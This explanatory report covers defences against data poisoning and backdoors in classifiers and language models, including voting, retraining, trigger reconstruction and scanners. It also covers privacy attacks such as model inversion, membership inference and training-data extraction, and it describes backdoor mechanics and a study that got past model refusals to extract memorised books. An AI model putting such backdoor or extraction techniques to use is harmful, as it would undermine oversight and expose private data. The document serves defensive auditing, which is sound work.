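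| Traffic signs | Labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

Splitting the data into more parts raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of parts, but leaves each classifier less to learn from. On CIFAR-10 with untrusted pictures, going from 50 to 250 parts worsened both accuracy and the guarantee. With untrusted labels, the loss of accuracy was small. The agency's volunteer map labels belong to this second case. With 50 parts, 30 false labels in one district could overturn even a unanimous vote. With 250 parts, they couldn't overturn a lead of more than 60 votes, but each classifier would have only about 80 of the 20,000 labels.

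### What voting costs

Training many models need not take longer than training one, because each sees less data and can be smaller. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. One large network took 5.3 hours to train, and 16 narrower ones took 2.9 hours in total. However, the 16 networks took about six to eight times as long as the large one to classify 50,000 pictures.

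The amount of data is usually the tighter limit. Wang and Feizi estimate how many parts a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of examples one classifier needs. If the agency's classifier needs 2,000 labelled buildings to work well, 20,000 buildings allow ten parts, and the guarantee cannot exceed five changes. A better voting scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting already comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided each classifier learns from as few examples as possible.

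A good base model reduces the number of examples needed, but the guarantee covers only the data that the agency split, not the base model. If all 50 classifiers start from the same backdoored base model, all 50 may respond to its trigger.

Voting works much better for the agency's four-grade classifier than for a large language model. Few organisations could afford to train 50 large language models, and a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, many of them equally acceptable, so the votes are split among many tokens. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calls ordinary partition voting fundamentally unsuited to generating text. Its alternative calculates the smallest number of poisoned examples that could make the models produce one specified harmful token or phrase. The guarantee covers only that token or phrase, and the method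 is still expensive. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes the system respond faster but weakens the guarantee.

Differential privacy also limits the influence of a few poisoned examples, and robust averaging does a similar job for updates from partner agencies.

### Further training on clean data

The agency can't split the training data of a downloaded base model, because it never had that data. It can instead continue training the model on data it trusts, in the hope of removing any backdoor. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted faded only slowly unless the new examples dealt with the planted behaviour.

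Stronger kinds of training have also failed. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors planted by Hubinger's group survived three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

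A more promising method, called targeted latent adversarial training, changes the model's internal numbers instead of its prompts. Someone must first specify the unwanted behaviour. During training, a program then changes those numbers to bring out that behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this method improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

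A lower attack success rate doesn't prove that a backdoor has gone. The model may still recognise the trigger but no longer act on it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measures recognition separately by training models to produce a fixed phrase when they recognise a trigger, such as a certain city or language, before they carry out the harmful task. If retraining stops the task but the phrase still appears, the weights still encode the trigger, and later training might connect it to the harmful behaviour again. This method works only in experiments, because a real attacker wouldn't add such a phrase.

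The act of fine-tuning can itself trigger a backdoor, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites. A model could therefore pass every test when the agency downloads it and misbehave after fine-tuning, so the agency should test it at both points.

The surest remedy is to delete the poisoned examples and train again from a clean starting point, but only an organisation that has the training data and has found the poison can do this. An agency that cannot do so can get some idea of whether retraining works by planting a harmless backdoor in a private copy of the model, retraining that copy on clean data and checking whether the backdoor survives. If it does, the agency has no reason to think that the same retraining would remove an attacker's backdoor.

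### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in vision-language models, shows that a model can get almost the same score on an ordinary test whether or not its backdoor works. It tested 12 attack methods on two open models, poisoning about 1% of the fine-tuning data. Some attacks aimed to make the model refuse to answer whenever a trigger appeared. In these attacks, the LLaVA model scored 75.2 on a standard test of questions about pictures when a text trigger succeeded every time, and 75.3 when a small image patch never succeeded.

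In both models tested, text triggers nearly always succeeded at four of the five aims. They were less reliable at making a model mistake one concept for another, with success rates from 18% to 78%. When a trigger combined words with an image pattern, the words usually had the stronger effect. If the agency uses such a model to write damage reports, it should test both the pictures and the text that accompanies them.

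Some tests do pick up side effects. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, compared backdoored language models with versions fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Accuracy hardly changed on three of four benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the change ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. The agency couldn't easily use this to check a downloaded model, because it wouldn't have the clean version to compare it with. A score a few points away from expectations could have many innocent causes.

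### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a search for the trigger itself. In a clean classifier, it usually takes a large change to turn pictures of every kind into the same grade. In a backdoored one, a small patch is enough. To use this difference, the agency would

1. choose one grade, such as "none", as the attacker's possible target;
2. create a pattern p, and a mask m that sets how much of each pixel the pattern covers, from 0 (none) to 1 (all);
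3. apply them to several hundred clean pictures, so that each picture x becomes (1 − m) × x + m × p;
4. adjust p and m, using gradients, to minimise the loss for the grade "none" plus λ × (the sum of m), where λ is a penalty that keeps the mask small;
5. repeat the search for the other grades;
6. flag any grade that needs a much smaller mask than the rest.

Suppose the four masks cover 410, 380, 450 and 30 pixels. The median is 395, and the distances from it are 15, 15, 55 and 365, whose own median is 35. The usual outlier score divides a mask's distance from the median by 1.4826 times that typical distance:

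365 / (1.4826 × 35) ≈ 7

A score above 2 is suspicious, so the agency should look at the 30-pixel pattern and try it on new pictures. That trial would be better evidence than the score, because four grades are very few for this kind of comparison.

The search needs the weights and some clean pictures, but not the training data. It also depends on the trigger being small and working on almost any picture. It could miss a faint pattern spread across the whole image, because that would need a large mask. In *BackdoorVLM*, such a pattern made LLaVA refuse 97% of the time, although the small patch had failed. The search could also miss a trigger that works only on concrete buildings, and it would miss a targeted error with no trigger, such as false labels for one district. It may also raise a false alarm if a clean classifier reacts strongly to a patch that looks like an intact roof.

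Language models are much harder to search for triggers. A program can change a pixel slightly and see whether the result improves, but it can't change one word gradually into another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The tester may also have to reconstruct the attacker's intended output, which can be any text rather than one of four grades. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a search that reconstructs a ten-token trigger and a 20-token output, then measures how often adding the trigger to harmless prompts produces that output.

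### Scanners for language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid most of that search by extracting the trigger from the model itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and collects its output under 510 sampling settings. It then picks out recurring fragments of text, which are likely to include the trigger.

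Next, the scanner adds each candidate to a few ordinary questions and measures three signs of a real trigger: unusually low attention from the question's tokens to the trigger's tokens, more predictable output, and an answer that differs from what the model would normally write. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code in response to the trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five fixed-sentence models it missed, it either didn't isolate the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank it in the top ten. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves.

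The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

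They also say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the attacker's aim. That is true of the search for candidates, but the final check used a different score for each of the two behaviours. The insecure-code score, for example, came from a program that looks for security flaws. Someone worried about a different behaviour, such as biased advice, would have to design a suitable score. Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that no one can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. Models respond to countless harmless cues, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, and a scanner needs a way to tell those from an attack.

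In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to fear, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model. The simplest method worked best. It added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the result shows that a tester can recognise the trigger after trying it. A real tester's list might not include the trigger, particularly if it is a whole phrase.

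The table compares the methods. The figures for BAIT and ICLScan, both from 2025, come from tests that Bullwinkel and colleagues ran on their own fixed-sentence models.

| Method | Access needed | What the tester must know | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | How to score the unwanted behaviour | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; 5 of 6 with insecure code |
| BAIT | Probabilities of output tokens | That the output is fixed | 43% to 92%, depending on the model family |
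| ICLScan | Queries | The unwanted behaviour | 0% to 67%, depending on the model family |
| Token look-up | Queries, about 3.6 million per model | The behaviour, and a list that includes the trigger | Nearly all effective ones |
| Gradient search for prompts | Weights | The behaviour | None |
| Search using the curvature of the loss | Weights | The behaviour | 42% |

BAIT often chose a string that scored higher than the attacker's real output, so it needed a second language model to judge its findings. The gradient search found prompts that broke the models' safety training in general and were unrelated to the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues still consider these prompts useful, because a model that is unusually easy to break is suspect.

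The test raised no false alarms in 13 models, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of about 20% could do the same by luck. On a public site with over a million models, even a 1% rate would mean thousands of models were wrongly flagged.

The detection rates also depend on how the attacker trained the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors did much worse when the attacker had trained more or less intensively on the poison than is usual in standard benchmarks. Attackers can also interfere with the signals a detector measures. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, presents an attack that manipulates a model's attention directly while keeping its average attention pattern close to normal. Bullwinkel and colleagues measure attention to one candidate at a time, so their scanner might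 still detect this attack.

Defenders have made some progress against attackers who hide the evidence of a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Against three attacks that pushed this evidence into deeper layers, the paper's earlier method recovered eight of twelve triggers, and an improved method recovered all twelve.

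### Backdoors with no fixed trigger or output

Most of these tests assume that the attacker chose a specific trigger and result before training. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in vision-language models that lets the attacker choose the result after training. The attacker makes each poisoned example by pasting a small picture over the top left corner of a larger one and replacing the caption with a description of the small picture. After training on many different pairs, the model learns to describe whatever is in the corner and ignore the rest.

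The attacker can later pick any caption, find or generate a matching picture, and compute faint noise or a meaningless-looking patch that produces similar features in a public image-processing model. Adding the noise or patch to the corner of a new picture makes the poisoned model write the chosen caption. The attacker must contribute some training examples and submit a picture, but doesn't need access to the victim's weights. Lin and colleagues report that the attack also worked against several classical defences. A search like Neural Cleanse would find little, because the attack has no single target output.

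In this case, the training data is easier to check than the model. Each poisoned training example contains an ordinary, visible picture in the corner and a caption that doesn't fit the main scene, which a reviewer might well notice. The noise is a disguise for later use.

In language models, the trigger may be a subject instead of a phrase. Some of the *ToxScreen* models write negatively about a famous person whenever that person comes up. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The paper didn't test Microsoft's full scanner, but that scanner depends on the trigger appearing in leaked text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models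 at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, may miss other types of backdoor, and hasn't yet been tried on models that handle images. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

Monitoring the model in use may catch some of what a scan misses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple classifier used a model's internal numbers to detect when it was about to misbehave. Without knowing the trigger, the classifier scored a triggered case higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. The models were laboratory examples, and an attacker who knew about the monitor could train a model to evade it.

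### Choosing tests by access

The more backdoors a scanner is likely to miss, the less a clean scan should reassure the agency. Suppose the agency initially puts the chance that a language model has a backdoor at 1%. If a scanner finds 88% of all backdoors and gives no false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.12%. If half of the likely backdoors are of a type the scanner can't find, and it finds 88% of the rest, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.56%.

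The agency can partly measure how well its tests detect backdoors by planting harmless ones of several types in copies of the model and counting how many the tests find. It can then include these figures in an acceptance report. The table lists the tests possible at each level of access and the most the agency could conclude from a clean result.

| Access | Possible tests | What a clean result allows the agency to say |
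|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Screening the data; training on separate parts and voting; every test in the rows below | With voting: "Changing up to r training examples would not have changed this answer", for each picture, if the base model is sound. Without voting: "We found no poison of the types we looked for." |
| Weights only | Trigger reconstruction for a classifier; a scanner for a language model; trying many tokens for each feared behaviour; monitoring internal numbers during use | "Our tests found no backdoor, and they found this share of the ones we planted ourselves." This doesn't cover other types of trigger or behaviours that nobody scored. |
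| Queries only | Accuracy tests on the agency's own pictures; trying suspected triggers; ICLScan for a known behaviour in a language model; logging odd answers during use | After n randomly chosen normal inputs with no harmful answer: "Harmful answers to inputs like these are probably rarer than 3 in n." This says almost nothing about a trigger that the agency didn't try. |

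## Measuring what a released model reveals about its training data

A damage classifier with no backdoor can still reveal private facts about the households in the inspection records. The disaster agency can measure this more directly than it can search for a backdoor, because it can check an attacker's guesses against the records. But a correct guess may reflect a general pattern among houses rather than a leak from anyone's record, so most of the measurements below need a comparison with people or houses outside the training data.

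### Guessing a hidden attribute

The term "model inversion" comes from a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes. Medical researchers had published a formula that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other details. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether an attacker with the formula, a patient's actual dose and some background facts could work backwards to the patient's genetic variant.

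The attacker tries each possible variant in turn. The formula gives a predicted dose for that variant, and its published error rate shows how likely the actual dose would be if the prediction were right. The attacker multiplies this likelihood by how common the variant is:

weight of a variant = share of people who have it × likelihood of the known dose given that variant

Suppose that 70% of people have variant A and 30% have variant B, and that the patient's dose has a likelihood of 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B. The weights are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Dividing by their total gives the probability of B:

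0.24 / (0.14 + 0.24) ≈ 0.63

The probability of the rarer variant has risen from 30% to 63%, but an attacker who guessed it would still be wrong more than a third of the time. If other facts about the patient are missing, the attacker adds up the weights over all the values those facts could take. This method makes the fewest errors possible for an attacker who knows only how common each value is and treats the attributes as independent. Real attributes are often related, in which case the method can do much worse.

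For one gene, the attack correctly predicted the variant for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. The attack's accuracy was about five percentage points lower than that of a model trained on the patients' data specifically to predict the gene. For the other gene, always guessing the most common variant was correct 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the purpose-built model improved on that.

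Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) acknowledge in *Algorithms that remember* that some critics saw no breach of privacy here. The dose depends on the gene, so a doctor who had learned this from a textbook could make a similar guess about any patient. A patient who refused to join the study would have been just as exposed.

Comparing patients inside and outside the training data shows that the critics were mostly right about this model. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues built the formula from the records of 2,644 patients and held back another 853. The attack was three percentage points more accurate for the patients in the training data, and a gap remained on average when the researchers divided the patients in 100 other ways. So of the 22-point improvement over guessing, about 19 points would also have applied to patients outside the training data, and about three came from having their records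 in it.

The gap in accuracy between people in the training data and everyone else can be much wider. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes attacks on two decision trees that anyone could use on a commercial site. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, and these two were trained on surveys that also asked about infidelity and pornography. An attacker using the warfarin method would have wrongly concluded almost 60% of the time that a respondent had watched a pornographic film in the past year. But the site also showed how many respondents had followed each path through the tree. With those counts, the attack produced no false positives for people in the survey, though it was far less reliable for everyone else.

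The counts help by ruling out answers. If no respondent who matches the known facts followed the path for "yes", a person known to have taken the survey must have answered "no". The agency should therefore review everything it publishes with the classifier, including tables of how many buildings of each type were used in training.

### Reconstructing a face

An attacker can't try every possible value of a picture. The pictures in the 2015 face experiment had 10,304 pixels, each of which could take many shades of grey. The researchers used gradients instead, as training does, but to adjust the picture and not the weights:

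new picture = old picture − λ × gradient of (1 − score for the target person)

Here λ sets the size of each step. The attack starts from a blank picture and ends after 5,000 steps or when the score stops improving.

Fredrikson and colleagues trained three classifiers on seven pictures of each of 40 people, then reconstructed all 40 faces from each classifier. They asked paid workers to match each reconstruction to one of five photographs or answer that none matched. For the simplest classifier, workers were right 75% of the time, and the most skilled workers were right about 95% of the time. Faces reconstructed from the two more complex classifiers were fainter or blurrier, but workers still did at least twice as well as chance.

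The simplest face-recognition classifier has no hidden layers, so it stores one weight per pixel for each person. Those weights form a rough picture of what distinguishes that person's face. In a deep network, a huge number of pictures can score highly for the same person, and most of them look like noise. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier attempts to invert even simple neural networks had produced nothing convincing.

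*The Secret Revealer* revived the attack by adding a generative model, a program that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker trains the generator on public photographs of other people and then searches over its list of numbers, w, instead of over pixels. Later attacks follow the same pattern, which is to minimise

−log(target person's score for the picture made from w) + λ × (penalty for an unnatural picture)

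where λ now sets the weight of the penalty. Every picture the generator makes looks more or less like a face, so the search only has to find the right one. This also creates a new way to be fooled, because a sharp, realistic face may belong to nobody in the training data.

### Weights, scores or labels

An attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient exactly, but one who sees only scores has to estimate it by changing each pixel slightly and querying the model again. In the 2015 experiment, this took about 20,600 queries per step. The whole attack still needed only about a minute for the simplest classifier, but for each of the other two, at about 70 milliseconds a query, it would have taken 50 to 80 days. A generator makes the search much faster because there are far fewer numbers to vary.

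Attacks exist even for services that return only a label. The attacker generates slight variations of a face, notes which ones the model no longer gives the target's label, and moves away from them. An attacker may also be able to obtain weights by querying a model. Wang and Luan cite work in which someone copied a model through its public service and could then run inversion attacks on the copy. Hiding the weights therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. The gradients that partners exchange during training reveal more than any of these outputs and need a separate test.

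### Whether the reconstructed face is the right one

Most studies since *The Secret Revealer* have scored inversion attacks with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the model under attack. An attack counts as a success if the second classifier identifies the reconstructed face as the target's. By this measure, recent attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that many of these successes look nothing like the target. The search accepts any picture that scores high, including one that merely exploits a quirk of the classifier. Another classifier trained on the same photographs for the same task is likely to share the quirk and make the same mistake. To test this, the researchers showed a second classifier reconstructions that did not resemble the target. In three comparisons,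 it identified them as the target 74% to 98% of the time. When the researchers instead used photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name, the classifier gave the paired name less than 1% of the time.

That comparison is a little too favourable to their explanation. A random stranger need not resemble the target, whereas a failed reconstruction may have the right hair, skin tone or jaw and still not pass for the person. Photographs of lookalikes would have been a stricter control. Either way, the second classifier is a poor test of whether someone could recognise the face.

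Their replacement is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model that accepts images. The researchers give it the reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the target, and it answers yes or no to whether they show the same person. On ordinary photographs, it answered yes for about 94% of matching pairs and 4% of non-matching pairs. The researchers then rescored 27 combinations of attacks, defences and models. The table shows some of the results, with a label-only attack from their supplementary experiments in the last row.

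| Attack | Pictures used to train the generator | Standard score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | Public photographs | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI | Public photographs | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI | Faces in works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI | Other people in the same photo collection | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI | Public photographs from elsewhere | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| KEDMI | Other people in the same photo collection | 73.1% | 69.5% |
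| BREP-MI, labels only | Not specified | 80.9% | 72.9% |

The third row is the clearest sign that the standard score is flawed. A generator trained on art can hardly produce a convincing photograph of a particular person, yet the second classifier identified the target in nearly three-quarters of the results.

No attack reached 80% on the new test, but several came close, so the threat is smaller than researchers had claimed and still serious. The attacks did best when the generator had been trained on pictures much like the private ones. If the agency's audit used public pictures unlike the private ones, the classifier would therefore look safer than it is.

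In the rescored experiments with PPA, networks of the same family with 18, 101 and 152 layers scored between 28% and 30%. The highest score, 47%, came from MobileNet-V2, a network designed to be small enough for phones. These results complicate the common belief, repeated in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), that complex models are particularly vulnerable because they memorise more. They come from one attack on one set of faces, but the agency shouldn't assume that a smaller model is more private.

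Gemini makes mistakes too. Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Where people saw no match, Gemini still answered yes 22.9% of the time according to one table in the paper and 15.1% according to another. Both figures are far above its 4% error rate on ordinary photographs. If s is the share of real matches it accepts (95.2%) and f its false-positive rate, then

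true success rate = (share of "yes" answers − f) / (s − f)

For the attack whose result fell from 91.4% to 28.4%, the correction gives about 17% with the lower error rate and 8% with the higher one. This is rough, because the error rate must differ between attacks. It can't be 15% for the generator trained on art, where Gemini answered yes only 1.6% of the time. The new test is a clear improvement, but an auditor should still have people check a sample.

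### Detecting whether a record was in the data

The simplest form of membership inference looks for records to which the model gives unusually confident scores. But an obviously destroyed building gets a confident score whether or not the agency trained on it. A stronger method, from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022) by Nicholas Carlini and others, adjusts for how easy each record is. The attacker trains many models on similar data, half with the record in question and half without, and notes the scores that each group gives it. The attacker then looks up the record's score from the real model and calculates

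P(this score | record in the training data) / P(this score | record not in the training data)

A high ratio points to a member.

The same paper argues against judging such attacks by their average accuracy. Suppose 1,000 of a region's 100,000 households asked for an inspection, and an attacker wants to know which. One attack detects 60% of them but wrongly flags 40% of the other households, producing 600 correct names and 39,600 wrong ones. A household on that list has only a 1.5% chance of having asked for an inspection. Another attack detects 5% of the households that asked and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others, producing 50 correct names and about 10 wrong ones, so the attacker can be 83% sure of each.

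On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the first attack would be 60% accurate and the second about 52%, barely better than guessing, yet only the second would give results that someone could act on. Auditors therefore fix a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and report the share of members detected at that rate. An attack that does no better than guessing would detect about 0.1% of members.

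Large language models are harder targets, at least for text from their first stage of training. Duan and colleagues, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), found that existing attacks hardly beat guessing on a family of open models. They also showed that an attack can score well by recognising newer topics if the known members were written before a certain date and the non-members after it. To avoid this, an auditor has to choose members and non-members at random from the same pool.

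### Making a language model repeat its training data

If the agency fine-tuned a language model on its inspectors' notes, it would also have to test for memorised text. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a passage and see whether it produces the rest word for word. The model is much more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in the training data than text that appears once.

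*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) showed that training data could be extracted from a commercial chatbot. When the researchers told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it eventually produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. With queries costing about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data.

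More recent work has concentrated on books. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues tested models with public weights and found that most had not memorised most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely. Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial services in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), asking each model to continue the opening of a book and then repeatedly asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the unaltered prompt, and the researchers recovered 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel in long, nearly exact passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers tried many variations of the prompt until one worked. They recovered 95.8% of a book from Claude but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which soon refused to continue.

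All four companies have since released newer models, so the percentages apply only to the versions tested. The experiment shows that refusals and filters can fail to stop a model from reproducing memorised text. It is much weaker evidence about private records, because a famous novel appears all over the web, while an inspector's note probably appears once. The researchers also already had the novel's text to check against.

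The agency can test its own model with canaries, which are invented secrets that it adds to the training data on purpose. For example, it could insert a note with a random six-digit door code. After training, it ranks all million possible codes by how likely the model finds each one in that sentence. *The Secret Sharer* (2019), which proposed this test, defines

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

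The exposure is about 20 if the true code ranks first, and 1 if it ranks 500,000th, which is no better than chance. The agency can insert some canaries once and others five or twenty times to find out how often a note must be repeated before its model memorises it.

A test should also sample many answers. If a model reproduces a passage once in a thousand attempts on average, a single attempt will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting it.

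### When a model is itself personal data

European data protection law treats a database of inspection records as personal data, which gives rights to the people in it and duties to whoever holds it. Lawyers have usually treated a trained model as intellectual property, but Veale and colleagues argued in 2018 that a model vulnerable to inversion could also count as personal data.

A model that reveals its training data has been compared with pseudonymised data, in which names are replaced with codes and the key is kept elsewhere. Pseudonymised data is still personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In this comparison, the model corresponds to the coded records, and any other dataset about the same people corresponds to the key. Whether a person is legally identifiable depends on the means of identification somebody is reasonably likely to use, considering cost, time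 and available technology. In *Breyer*, the EU's Court of Justice held that data can be personal even if no single party holds all the information needed to identify someone. In *Nowak*, it read "any information" about a person broadly enough that membership of a training set would probably qualify.

If the argument holds, passing an invertible model to another organisation without a legal basis could amount to a data breach. The recipient might have to disclose where the model came from, and a person in the training data could ask for erasure, which might mean retraining the model without their record. Veale and colleagues had doubts about this outcome because they knew of no real attacks at the time and found it arbitrary that people's rights should depend on a security flaw. Their definition of inversion requires the recovered facts to be more accurate for people in the training data than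 for others, so the warfarin comparison also matters legally.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the chance of obtaining it through queries, even by accident. Regulators decide case by case and can look at how the developer tested the model against attribute inference, membership inference, inversion and the repetition of training data. A developer with no test results will therefore have little evidence that its model is anonymous.

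A later judgment, *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), may narrow the pseudonymisation argument. The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because some recipients have no reasonable way to identify the people. The case concerned written comments passed to a consultancy, so it would apply to models only by analogy. The agency's classifier could then be personal data for a partner that holds matching addresses but not for a foreign university that holds nothing else about the households. If the agency put the model on the open web, it would still have to judge what others could do with it.

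### An audit before release

The agency should plan the audit before training, because it needs records that the classifier has never used. It would

1. list who will see labels, scores or weights, and test at the most generous level that any outsider will have;
2. choose 3,000 inspection records at random and keep them out of training, including any duplicates;
3. run membership inference on these and on 3,000 training records, and report the share of members detected at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%;
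4. try to infer each sensitive field, such as whether the house was occupied, for both groups, and compare the results with each other and with always guessing the commonest value;
5. attempt image reconstruction if any class corresponds to one person or one property, and have people compare the results with real pictures, including some that don't match;
6. for a language model, search for canaries and real notes, with many samples for each prompt;
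7. repeat the tests on the finished service, with its filters switched on, and again whenever the model changes.

With 3,000 held-out records, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means three false alarms, so that figure will be rough. The agency could hold back more records, but training on fewer would make the classifier less accurate. It should also look at which records the attack identifies with confidence. If these are 40 of the 3,000 members, and most are unusual buildings in small villages, the average for the whole set will not show that those households are most at risk.

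Suppose the audit detects 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and its occupancy guesses are correct for 71% of training houses and 70% of held-out houses. Always guessing "occupied" would be correct for 65%. The one-point difference between training and held-out houses is within the range of chance for groups of this size, so most of what the classifier reveals about occupancy is a general pattern among houses. Detecting members at 20 times the rate expected by chance, however, is a leak about particular records, and the agency should fix it before opening the service. A result close to chance would justify release only if the attacks the agency expects are no stronger than those in the audit, so the report should name each attack, the number of queries and the access it assumed.

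## Training on shared or rented computers

An attacker who can watch a model being trained gets more information than one who can only query the finished model, and an attacker who takes part in the training can also change its result. The disaster agency faces both risks because it trains its classifier with two partner agencies on a cloud company's processors.

### Who sees what

On a rented cluster, one customer copies its data to another company's machines and does all the training there. In federated learning, participants send their updates to a central server, which averages them and sends new weights back to every participant. On an open network, volunteers or paid strangers contribute computers over the internet. Each computer may train a copy of the whole model on a share of the data, or it may hold only a few layers and pass its intermediate results, called activations, to the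 computer that holds the next layers.

| Arrangement | Who can see raw examples | Who can see gradients or activations | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cluster | The operator, unless the hardware prevents it | The operator | The operator |
| Federated learning | Only the participant that owns them | The combining machine | Any participant; the combining machine |
| Open network, whole model on each computer | Whoever receives that share of the data | The computers that exchange updates | Any contributor |
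| Open network, model split into stages | Usually whoever holds the first stage | The neighbouring stages | Any contributor |

In some systems, participants send updates directly to their neighbours instead of to a machine that combines them. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) point out in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that this is worse for privacy, because any participant can attack its neighbours.

Even with an honest combining machine, a participant can learn about the others' updates by subtracting its own from the total. If the agency's update for some weight is 0.9 and the average of all three is 1.0, the other two must add up to 3 × 1.0 − 0.9 = 2.1. With only two participants, subtraction gives the other's exact update.

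### Why a gradient gives away its example

A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, the bias. One output of a layer with three inputs is

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Let e be the rate at which the loss rises as this output rises, which is the output's error. Raising w₁ slightly raises the output by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is e × x₁. Raising b raises the output by the same amount, so the gradient for b is just e. Together:

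gradient for the weights = e × (x₁, x₂, x₃)

gradient for the bias = e

Anyone who sees both can divide one by the other. If the bias gradient is 0.2 and the weight gradient is (0.1, −0.06, 0.4), the input was

(0.1, −0.06, 0.4) / 0.2 = (0.5, −0.3, 2)

Those numbers might be a house's age, floor area and distance from a river, each on a standard scale. The attacker can recover them exactly without knowing the weights or the label. In a deeper layer, the division gives that layer's input, a processed version of the record.

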